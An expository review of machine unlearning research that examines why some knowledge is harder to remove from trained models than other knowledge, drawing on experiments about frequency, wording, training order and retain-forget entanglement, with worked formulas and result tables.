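# The spectrum of unlearning hardness: why some knowledge is harder to remove from AI models

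## Liu's question and what "hard to unlearn" can mean

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data, or a chosen piece of knowledge, from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave researchers an early reason to work on it. The article lets people ask companies to delete their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Developers and regulators have since also wanted to remove copyrighted text, outdated facts and dangerous technical knowledge.

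Some of these removals look far easier than others. Ken Ziyu Liu (2024), in the blog post *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, called this range a "spectrum of unlearning hardness" and asked how to characterize and measure it. Researchers are still working on the question. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) observes that unlearning reliably removes some examples while others persist, and looks for the reason in the model's internal structure.

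### How a language model comes to hold a fact

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pre-training, developers run it on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. At each step, an algorithm computes the model's loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. Nobody enters facts one by one, so here a model holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

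Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model acquires facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pre-training of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and inserted passages about invented entities, up to ten times each at intervals of 100 steps. Each encounter raised the probability of the right completion almost at once, and the probability then fell as training moved on to other text. The model kept the sum of many small gains, minus the losses in between. A fact acquired this way is not stored in a single place. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete a single training example in a model's parameters as one would delete a database entry.

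Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often questions paired with answers. It works the same way as pre-training, but the developer usually knows exactly what the dataset contains. Liu considers fine-tuning data "a lot more tractable" to unlearn than pre-training data.

### How unlearning works

An unlearning request splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the data or facts to remove, and a retain set, which holds the rest. A model trained from scratch on only the retain set is called the retrained model, and the forget set cannot have influenced it. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, therefore define the ideal unlearning method as one that yields the same distribution of models as retraining. They use a distribution because random choices during training make each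 run produce a slightly different model.

This standard is mostly impractical for large language models because retraining costs too much and outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*). Most methods therefore use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model, usually by further training, without guaranteeing that the result will match a retrained model.

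The simplest such method is gradient ascent, which reverses the training procedure so that each step raises the loss on the forget set and makes the model worse at predicting those texts. But the loss has no upper limit. It keeps rising as the probability of the forgotten answer approaches zero, so the procedure keeps changing the model long after the answer has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero, forgetting improved briefly and then worsened, and the output turned to gibberish.

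Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), scales down the gradient ascent step as the answer to be forgotten becomes less likely. The scaling depends on r, the probability the model now gives that answer divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. With the method's tuning parameter set to 1, the NPO step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r/(1 + r). At the start r is 1, so the two steps are equal. When the answer is a tenth as likely as before, the multiplier is about 0.18, and at a hundredth it is about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

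Either method works better when researchers add ordinary training on examples from the retain set, so that each update raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the retain set low. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods and ranked SimNPO first, though they had reservations about the ranking procedure. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that corrects for the length of the answer.

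### Liu's spectrum

Liu illustrates the spectrum with three examples. Car accidents in Palo Alto, a small Californian city, rarely appear in text and should be easy to unlearn. "Biden is the US president" (Liu was writing in May 2024) appears constantly and should be harder. Fundamental facts like "the sun rises every day" should be harder still.

According to Liu, more fundamental knowledge is harder to unlearn because it is connected to more other knowledge, as a premise or a consequence, so more must be removed along with it. Liu calls the range of knowledge that must be removed the unlearning scope and supposes that it grows exponentially. The scope is already unclear for the middle example, the fact about Biden. News reports, books and text messages all contain that fact in different forms, and Liu wonders whether unlearning Joe Biden also entails unlearning the color of Biden's cat.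 The most fundamental facts may be connected to so many others that nobody can remove them without leaving the model with contradictions and making it less useful. Liu concludes that some requests are "simply unsatisfiable", meaning that any attempt will have flaws.

Liu presents this as intuition, and the post includes no measurements to support the ordering or the exponential growth. The examples also differ in several ways at once. Biden's presidency appears in text more often than a given car accident and is better connected to other facts. The daily sunrise is even better connected, but people seldom state it, so a sentence stating it may well be rarer than the one about Biden. A model could also infer from much other text that the sun rises every day. Liu acknowledges that embeddedness is only one factor and mentions training order as another, though two plausible intuitions about its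 effect conflict.

Liu closes with four questions:

- Do easy data (a local news event) and hard data (cats have four legs) differ in kind, or only in degree?
- If there is a spectrum, does some threshold separate what a model can unlearn from what it cannot or should not, and could a classifier, or even a human, tell which side a request falls on?
- How does hardness relate to data attribution, the tracing of a model's output back to the training data responsible for it? If a piece of knowledge traces back to a larger share of the data, is it harder to remove?
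- Can anyone benchmark hardness, and with which metrics?

The last of these really comes first. Any answer about thresholds or differences in kind will depend on what one measures.

### The easy end: fictitious authors

Much of the evidence on unlearning in language models comes from *TOFU*, a benchmark that belongs near the Palo Alto end. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. They had in mind a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. If someone appears in the training data only a few times, they reasoned, one can hope to remove the facts about that person without corrupting the rest of the model. Because the authors are invented, researchers can also fine-tune a reference model on the remaining authors alone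 with little compute, which gives them something close to a retrained model to compare against.

Later work supports placing such facts at the easy end. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares fine-tuned and pre-trained knowledge in two models that handle images as well as text. During unlearning, fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while pre-trained knowledge decayed much more slowly. The paper's proposed explanation is that synthetic facts are relatively isolated, and that unlearning them may be little more than reversing recent fine-tuning. This is a reason for caution about any method whose evidence of success comes only from TOFU.

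How hard a request is depends partly on the unlearning method. Maini and colleagues measure forgetting by computing a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. This is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. They then test whether these ratios have the same distribution in the unlearned model as in the reference model. The p-value of the test is the forget quality, and a value below 0.05 means that the difference between the two models is statistically detectable. None of their four baseline methods reached 0.05 even when the request covered just two authors. This is stronger evidence of failure because a test on only 40 questions has little power to detect differences. Within months, Zhang and colleagues used NPO to get reasonable results when forgetting half of the authors, whereas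 earlier methods had struggled with a tenth.

### Three yardsticks

When researchers call a removal hard, they may have any of three measurements in mind, and the three can disagree.

**The gap from a retrained model.** TOFU's forget quality is one measure of this gap. Zhao and colleagues, who work with image classifiers small enough to retrain, use another, the "tug-of-war" score (ToW). They measure the accuracy of the unlearned model and of the retrained model on the forget set, on the retain set and on a test set of images that neither model trained on. Each comparison gives a gap, the absolute difference between the two accuracies, and the score combines them:

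ToW = (1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

In an invented example, the retrained model classifies 70% of the forget set correctly and the unlearned model 80%, a gap of 0.10. The gap is 0.02 on the retain set and 0.03 on the test set. The score is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.856, where 1 would be a perfect match. An unlearned model with only 60% accuracy on the forget set would get the same score, because the gap is absolute and forgetting too much also counts as an error. If good methods score lower on one forget set than on another, the lower-scoring set is harder by this measure. The score can miss differences between models, because two models can have equal accuracy while getting different images wrong.

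**Retention loss** is how much wanted knowledge or ability a model loses in reaching a given amount of forgetting. Measuring it doesn't require a retrained model, so it suits pre-trained knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* uses it to compare fine-tuned with pre-trained facts. Comparisons have to hold the amount of forgetting fixed, because a method that barely changes the model will show little loss on any unlearning request.

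A model may stop answering the questions used to unlearn a fact but still produce the fact in other contexts. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, then used only question-answer pairs to make them unlearn facts. The models stopped answering the questions but could often still supply the facts when completing a biography, especially the larger models. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this pattern "Form-Dependent Bias".

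Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, measured this by writing two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims from computer science papers and unlearning only one set. With gradient ascent plus retain-set training, OLMo-3-7B's exact-match score on that set fell from 94.2% to 58.2%. Its score on the other set fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%, so unlearning had barely removed the claims themselves. The same study also used NPO with retain-set training to remove claims in retracted papers from Llama-3-8B. This lowered the score on the questions not used for unlearning from 76.2% to 12.8%, but the model also lost more general knowledge, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, falling from 64.8% to 51.1%.

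How much surviving knowledge a test finds also depends on how thoroughly the tester looks. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a fact as surviving if any of several prompts, including nine paraphrases, brings it out. This raised measured accuracy on the forget set by 6 to 28% across unlearning methods. Accuracy also rose by 17% for the original model, which had unlearned nothing, so part of the increase comes from giving the model more attempts.

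Liu's sunrise example shows how widely the measures of unlearning can differ. Suppose the forget set contains every sentence in the training data that states that the sun rises every day. A model retrained without those sentences would still have read sunrise timetables, novels that describe mornings, and astronomy lessons, so it would surely give the same answer as before. The original model already matches the retrained one on this point, so unlearning has nothing to change. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe unlearning as "unnecessary or trivial" for examples that a model has barely memorized. In a footnote, Liu also expects an ideal method to leave a perfectly typical example alone.

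Suppose someone asks for a model that does not know that the sun rises. Training it to fail on that sentence would probably leave the fact available through questions about dawn, tomorrow or the length of a day, and training it to fail on all of those too would damage much that the model should keep. Retraining would not solve the problem, because leaving data out does not guarantee that a model cannot produce the content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number that a retrained model might still generate from what it has learned about other phone numbers. Widening the forget set to every text that implies a sunrise would leave the retrained model without a great deal that nobody asked to remove.

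If only a few local reports mention the Palo Alto accident, a model retrained without them would not know about it and so would differ from the original. Unlearning can probably remove this knowledge with little damage to the rest of the model. Measured by the change that retraining would make, the accident requires more unlearning than the sunrise does, which reverses the order of Liu's spectrum.

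## Frequent knowledge, and how and when the model learned it

Liu's examples differ in more than frequency, so they can't show whether frequency itself makes unlearning hard. Krishnan and colleagues tested this with their invented biographies by changing how often a fact appeared and holding everything else fixed. They then looked for the same effect in facts that a larger model had learned from the web.

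### Ten times as many biographies

They invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. Most people had one biography in the training data, but one group, about a sixth of the total, had ten each. The extra biographies stated the same facts using sentence templates drawn again each time, so this group had more varied wording as well as more repetition. A comparison group of the same size had one biography each.

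The researchers trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, from scratch on everyone's biographies and on questions about half of the people. The models also learned to answer questions about the other half. They learned the frequent group's answers sooner, but by the end of training they scored about 80% on both groups.

The researchers then used question-answer pairs to unlearn one attribute at a time, while training the model normally on the questions it was meant to retain. When they ran gradient ascent on the employer question in the smallest model, accuracy fell at a similar pace for both groups, to well below 20%. When the model had to complete a biography instead, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent group, a difference that testing only with questions would have missed.

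The frequent group was harder to unlearn at every model size, with both gradient ascent and SimNPO. Refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know", was the exception because it removed almost nothing from either group. Biography completion stayed above 98% for both.

The people were invented and their attributes were random, so the frequent group was no more famous than the other and no better connected to other facts. This is good evidence that exposure alone can make a fact harder to remove, at least in small models. But the experiment compared only two frequencies, so it provides little evidence about how hardness grows from ten exposures to a million.

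### Frequent facts from the web

To study real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occur within 200 tokens of each other in the model's pre-training corpus. They sorted each set of facts into three groups by this count, unlearned either the rarest or the most frequent group, and used the middle group as the retain set.

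| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Books and authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

At an equal loss of general usefulness, the model kept more of the frequent facts than the rare ones when asked reworded questions. In some runs it stopped producing the frequent answers but still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false test of the same facts. The effect looks weakest for books, where the frequencies differ least. According to the captions of the published plots, rare facts were easier to remove on both tests for capitals and Wikipedia facts, but on at most one test for books.

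These counts measure more than how often the model read the fact. China and Beijing occur together 28 million times in the corpus, compared with 44,341 for Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad. Few of those 28 million passages can actually state that Beijing is the capital of China. Most are presumably about diplomacy, trade, sport or air pollution, and each gives the model something else to connect with the pair. A high count therefore goes with fame and many associations, which Liu thinks make knowledge hard to unlearn.

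The count can also be too low. The rare group of books includes *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which occurs near Shakespeare's name only 128 times, surely because few people write out the full title. The fact that Shakespeare wrote *Othello* must appear far more often in the training data. Separating the effect of frequency from that of association would require comparing facts with equal counts but different numbers of connected facts. The OLMo experiment doesn't do this, so it supports Liu's ordering but doesn't establish the reason for it.

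Very frequent facts may matter less for practical unlearning than for the theory. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, observes that practitioners mostly want to remove information that appears rarely in the pre-training data, such as uncommon names and the dates of particular events.

### Text inserted a known number of times

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, built a set of models that could be used to test the effect of frequency more cleanly. They pre-trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data for some of the models, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed web documents that matched the insertions, so the counts are close to exact.

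They found that, at the same number of copies, the models memorized a text less well when the whole corpus was larger. A raw count therefore means little without the size of the corpus, and counts from different models aren't directly comparable. With repetition held fixed, the 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference in how well it memorized passages from popular and unpopular books, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight one. The researchers had expected the models to memorize passages from popular books better, since other web pages discuss them. These results don't show whether popularity makes a text harder to unlearn.

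Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. RMU and Representation Rerouting disrupt the model's internal representations of the forget set, while SatImp changes how much weight each token gets in the loss. The forget set was half of the texts inserted 256 times, either passages from unpopular books or biographies. The other half were similar texts that the model should keep. A successful method would bring the model down to the level of one never trained on the inserted texts, but only on the forget set.

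None of the three methods achieved this, though SatImp came closest. All three weakened the model on the forget set, but also on the neighboring texts and on similar texts it had never seen. These runs used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Using the neighboring texts instead left the overall pattern unchanged, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse.

Every text in the forget set had 256 copies, so the results don't show how repetition affects unlearning. Wei and colleagues kept the count constant so that it wouldn't distort the comparison between methods, citing work on frequency by Krishnan and colleagues. Researchers could run the same test on Wei and colleagues' models at 4, 16 and 64 copies, which would show how unlearning hardness changes with frequency when fame plays no part. There may be little to unlearn at a single copy, since Wei and colleagues could tell texts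 inserted once from texts never inserted only slightly better than chance.

### Varied wording and shared passages

A fact that appears often usually appears in many wordings, and this variety may itself affect how hard the fact is to unlearn. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned three language models on facts about fictitious people. One version of the data gave each fact a single wording ("Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father"), and another gave each fact three (such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry"). They then made the models unlearn some of the facts, using either gradient ascent or a task vector. The second method involves training a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, recording how its parameters change, and moving the original model's parameters in the opposite direction.

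Their main measure, Norm-AUC, combines forgetting and retention. They run an unlearning method at increasing strength and record the probability the model gives to facts in the forget and retain sets, using wordings it hasn't seen. They divide both by their values before unlearning, plot retained knowledge against unwanted knowledge, and take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the model loses wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate, and 1 would mean it loses the whole forget set before it loses anything else.

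Facts with three wordings were somewhat easier to unlearn than facts with one. Averaged over 24 combinations of model, dataset and unlearning procedure, Norm-AUC rose from 0.605 with one wording to 0.635 with three. Three wordings did at least as well as one in 19 of the 24 combinations. The largest gain was 0.10, and the largest loss was 0.04.

Total exposure differed between the two versions of the data. Llama2-7B, for example, was trained for five passes over either version, so it was shown each fact 5 times with one version and 15 times with the other. The facts shown more often were slightly easier to unlearn, which seems to contradict the biography experiment. Varied wording alone can't explain the conflict, because the frequent biographies had varied wording too.

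A likelier explanation is that Wu and colleagues reworded every fact, including the ones to keep, so the forget set became no more frequent relative to the retain set. Krishnan and colleagues made only one group more frequent, then tried to remove that group. Both results would make sense if hardness depends on how strongly the model has learned the forget set compared with everything else. Neither experiment tests this directly, and the comparison of wordings also lacks a control in which the model is trained on one wording three times as often.

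Varied wording in training might still help unlearning in its own right. After training on a single wording, Llama2-7B gave the right completion a probability of 0.95 in the sentence it had seen but only 0.47 in new ones. Training on three wordings raised the probability in new sentences to 0.68. The model trained on three wordings had learned something closer to a general fact, so unlearning one wording may carry over better to others.

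How the text grouped facts mattered more than the number of wordings. In another version of the data, Wu and colleagues put all the facts about a person into one paragraph, again in three variants, and then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts out of 862. Most paragraphs therefore mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Models trained on these paragraphs lost the facts to keep almost as fast as the facts to forget. Their Norm-AUC averaged 0.52 over 18 combinations, compared with 0.61 for models that had learned the same facts as single sentences, even though both groups had about the same knowledge before unlearning.

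Two changes made selective removal easier. When the researchers removed everything about 12 people instead of scattered facts about many, Norm-AUC rose in all 18 combinations, by 0.02 to 0.13. When they went back to scattered facts but built each paragraph from self-contained sentences, Norm-AUC rose by 0.09 to 0.14. Because the second change kept the same facts together in paragraphs, mixing facts within sentences must account for much of the difficulty. These results are for fine-tuned models. Web text mixes facts in the same way, but nobody has yet run the comparison in pre-training.

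### Early or late in training

Liu offers two conflicting intuitions about how training order affects unlearning. The first is that late examples may be easier to unlearn. A model usually makes smaller and smaller adjustments toward the end of training, so it has hardly changed since it saw a late example, and one could undo the last few updates or go back to a saved copy. Early examples are more difficult to undo because later learning builds on them. The second intuition is that late examples may be harder to unlearn, because models gradually forget what they have seen and have had less time to forget the late examples.

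*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five Llama and Qwen models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on four datasets, one after another. They repeated this with one dataset in first, second, third or last place, while the other three kept their order. They then had the models unlearn the dataset that had been moved, using only examples from that dataset.

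Their forget score is the fall in the average log probability of the response that the dataset had taught, together with 20 rewordings of it. A higher score means more forgetting after the same amount of unlearning. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Place of the unlearned dataset | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
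| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the dataset came last in training. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. Both exceptions involved SimNPO on a Qwen model. The first three positions in the training order showed no consistent ranking, so the effect seems to depend on whether the model trained on anything else between learning the dataset and unlearning it.

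This favors the intuition that fresh examples are harder to remove, but it's a weak test of the opposite view, that they are easier. The researchers restarted the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, for every dataset, so the last dataset could change the model as much as an earlier one. Liu's argument for easy late examples relies on smaller changes at the end. The later datasets also didn't obviously build on the first. And although the last dataset was the hardest to remove with gradient ascent, a developer who had saved a copy of the model before training on it could remove it completely by going back to that copy.

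Slow forgetting doesn't necessarily mean high retention loss, either. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the run that forgot most slowly also did the least damage to the model's knowledge of TOFU's fictitious authors. The researchers compared runs after equal amounts of unlearning, so it remains unclear which position would do the most damage at equal forgetting. The pattern can also reverse, as it did at a higher learning rate, when the smallest Qwen model forgot the last dataset most slowly and suffered the worst damage.

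Wei and colleagues pre-trained six Hubble models, inserting isolated passages and biographies during only one part of each run. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, so early text of this kind leaves little to unlearn. A model given the insertions only in the last quarter had memorized more than one given them throughout. These results don't show whether timing has the same effect on fundamental facts, which recur throughout training and on which later learning might depend.

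The order of training is separate from the order in which a developer makes several deletions. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) studies deletion order by starting from one trained model and varying the sequence.

### Why one procedure cannot suit every training history

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about training order in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The theorem covers models with more weights than the data can determine. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another trains on them in the reverse order. In the second stage, each model fits the new data while keeping its weights close to their values from the first stage. The two models end up with slightly different weights, even though they trained on the same data.

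Both models then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. In each step, the correct answers in the forget set push both models by the same amount, so they cancel out of the difference between the two, which leaves:

new difference = (I + M) × old difference, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Here X holds the inputs of the k examples in the forget set, η is the step size, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a difference unchanged. Multiplying by I + M enlarges any part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set. If that part grows by 10% per step, it is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models' predictions on new data therefore diverge exponentially, so at least one model must eventually be far from the retrained model that both were supposed to match.

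Part of this result comes from gradient ascent itself, which would move a single model away from any fixed target if it ran long enough. The experiments suggest that training order makes a difference before that happens, which is what matters in practice. Models with different training histories diverged within a few steps, including two pairs that had started with nearly identical predictions. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order.

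When a method sees only the forget set, hardness measured as the gap from a retrained model therefore depends partly on training history, which the method can't observe. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also train on the retain set, as those in the biography and Hubble experiments did. Such training might bring models with different histories back toward the same behavior, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

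## Knowledge entangled with what the model should keep

Training on the retain set during unlearning limits the damage to other knowledge, but it works less well when the forget set and the retain set rely on the same parts of the model. Researchers call this overlap entanglement. Wu and colleagues found one form of it when facts to forget and facts to keep had appeared in the same sentences of the training text. Facts that never appear together can also be entangled if the model represents them similarly.

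An image classifier gives the simplest case. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. The final layer then computes a score for each class by multiplying those numbers by the weights for that class and adding up the results. Suppose a step of gradient ascent lowers the "cat" score of image i. In the final layer, it does so by subtracting a multiple of i's representation, φᵢ, from the "cat" weights. This also changes the "cat" score of any other image j:

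change in j's score / change in i's score = (φᵢ · φⱼ) / (φᵢ · φᵢ)

The dot product φᵢ · φⱼ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. If the ratio is 0.9, image j's score falls nine-tenths as much as image i's, and if it is 0, j's score stays the same. Earlier layers are more complicated, but when the network processes inputs in similar ways, their scores still tend to change together.

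### Measuring entanglement

Zhao and colleagues were the first to test whether entanglement makes unlearning harder. Their Entanglement Score (ES) divides the spread within the two sets by the distance between them, using representations from just before the final layer of the original model:

ES = (retain spread + forget spread) / ½[(μR − μ)² + (μS − μ)²]

The spread of a set is the average squared distance of its examples from the set's mean. The retain set has mean μR, the forget set has mean μS, and the training data as a whole has mean μ. In an invented example, each image is represented by one number, and the two sets are the same size and each have a spread of 1. The score is 2/25 = 0.08 if their means are −5 and 5, and 2/0.25 = 8 if their means are −0.5 and 0.5.

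The researchers ranked all training images by their distance from μ and took three forget sets of 3,000 images each from different parts of the ranking. The most distant images formed the least entangled set. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. The table gives the tug-of-war score (ToW) for some of the methods they tried. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match with the retrained model.

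| Method on CIFAR-10 | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain-set training | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random relabelling | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set. Random relabelling trains the model to give wrong labels to the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the parameters that matter most for those images.

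Every method did worse at the highest level than at the lowest, both here and on two datasets with more classes. The drop varied widely: SCRUB lost 0.024, which is within its margin of error, while random relabelling lost 0.324. The two relabelling methods were clearly the worst on CIFAR-10, but one of them, SalUn, beat some of the other methods at the highest level on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

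Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling an image also pulls its neighbors in the retain set toward the wrong class. Their accuracy figures for SalUn on CIFAR-10 don't support this. At the highest level of entanglement, the model classified 99.97% of the retain set correctly, compared with 91.4% at the lowest. SalUn's ToW fell because the model forgot too much, classifying only 40.7% of the forget set correctly when the retrained model got 77.3%.

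The first row of the table shows a bigger problem. A model that had unlearned nothing also scored lower as entanglement rose, so the more entangled sets had more to unlearn. They contained more heavily memorized images, which a model gets right much more often if it trained on them. The average memorization score rose from 0.08 in the least entangled set to 0.39 in the most entangled one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of entanglement from that of memorization.

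Another of their forget sets suggests that a high Entanglement Score alone doesn't make unlearning hard by this measure. The 3,000 least memorized images had a score of 21,134, thirteen times that of the most entangled set in the table, yet the original model already had a ToW of 0.988. The score is probably so high because a forget set drawn from every class has a mean close to the overall mean, which makes the denominator tiny.

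The same two factors seem to go together in language models. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, report that texts more entangled with the retain set tend to be more memorized. They unlearned such texts more forcefully and penalized the model for forgetting more than a retrained model would. When they removed 5% of TOFU's authors with NPO and retain-set training, these changes raised forget quality from 0.09 to 0.79. Because they made both changes together, this result doesn't show how much the entanglement weighting contributed.

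### Removing one kind of fish

Most studies report average accuracy over the whole retain set, which can hide severe damage to a small part of it. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, looked at that part separately. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, and trained a classifier to name only the group. They then tried to make it stop recognizing aquarium fish as fish while still recognizing the other four kinds. These are the accuracies on the training images, in percent:

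| Method | Aquarium fish (forget) | Other fish (keep) | Other 95 classes (keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Further training on the retain set | 76.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.5 | 72.8 | 91.3 |
| SCRUB | 4.5 | 58.7 | 82.7 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 52.3 | 86.4 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 3.6 | 98.4 |
| Two-stage method | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

DELETE, a method designed to remove whole classes, erased the aquarium fish completely, along with almost all the other fish. Its average over the 99 retained classes would still be about 94.5%.

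The last row shows Cheng and colleagues' own method. Its first stage raises the loss on the aquarium fish while holding the loss on the 95 unrelated classes at its original level. This stage does not constrain the loss on the other fish, and the model's accuracy on them falls to 0.1%.

The second stage restores accuracy on the other fish. It computes the update that would most improve that accuracy, then removes any component that would change the average loss on the aquarium fish or on the unrelated classes. With this constraint alone, accuracy on the aquarium fish climbed back to 18.9%, because the model could relearn some of the images and do even worse on others while the average loss stayed level. The researchers therefore also penalized any drift in the distribution of losses on the aquarium fish from where the first stage had left it. The penalty is the average squared difference between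 the sorted current losses and the sorted losses from the end of the first stage. With this penalty, accuracy on the aquarium fish stayed at zero.

This is good evidence that hardness depends partly on the method. DELETE and the two-stage method started from the same model and data, and both made the model forget the aquarium fish completely. Yet DELETE removed almost all of the model's accuracy on the other fish, while the two-stage method lowered it by only about two percentage points. The model matters too. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a different type of network, SCRUB reduced accuracy on the aquarium fish to 1.9% and kept 99.98% on the other fish. A high retention loss with one method on one model therefore shows only that the method works poorly on that model.

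But entanglement still mattered. In a harder test, the researchers used a model that sorts faces by gender and by whether the person is smiling. They tried to remove older women without glasses from one of the four classes while keeping the other women in it. On new images, the model still recognized 25.5% of the faces it was meant to forget, and its accuracy on the other women in the class fell from 89.9% to 75.1%.

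The results also depend on what counts as success. Cheng and colleagues wanted accuracy on the forget set to be as low as possible, but a model retrained without any aquarium fish still classified 38.4% of them as fish, presumably because they look like other fish. If the goal is to match the retrained model, an accuracy of zero is a large error. Part of the difficulty comes from requiring the model to fail on images it could get right without training on them.

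### Fine-tuned and pre-trained knowledge

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* also attributes models' faster loss of fine-tuned knowledge than pre-trained knowledge to entanglement. The paper introduces GEMMU, a benchmark for models that handle images and text. The researchers paired real faces with fictitious people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then fine-tuned the models on the fictitious members of each pair. When they applied NPO with the same settings to both, the fictitious knowledge faded much faster. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods, because some removed very little and others wrecked the model.

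Forgetting speed and retention loss are separate measures, but other GEMMU results show how much a model can lose when real knowledge is removed. Gradient ascent with retain-set training cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions from 74.9% to 4.3% for the concepts to forget, and from 72.3% to 48.5% for the concepts to keep. RMU looked far better on another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, where it cut forget-set accuracy from 88.8% to 2.5% and retain-set accuracy by only 2.4 points. But RMU had mostly stopped the model from connecting the pictures to its knowledge of the concepts. When the questions gave the concept's name instead of a picture, the model still answered 83.9% correctly, down from 86.3%.

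The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why removing pre-trained knowledge must cost something. For fine-tuned knowledge, zero retention loss is possible in principle, because one can return to the parameters the model had before fine-tuning. For pre-trained knowledge, the target's score has to fall by some amount γ, and the argument makes three assumptions about the model near its current parameters:

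- The target's score can change by at most K per unit of movement in the parameters. The model therefore has to move a distance of at least γ/K.
- The model is already close to its best on the knowledge it should keep, so a small movement can improve that knowledge at a rate of at most ε₀.
- Moving a distance d in any direction carries a penalty of at least μd²/2 on the knowledge to keep.

Together these give:

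retention loss ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

The argument also requires ε₀ to be less than μγ/(2K), which makes the right-hand side positive. With invented values of K = 2, μ = 0.8, ε₀ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the loss is at least 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. Doubling the required forgetting to γ = 2 raises this minimum sixfold, to 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

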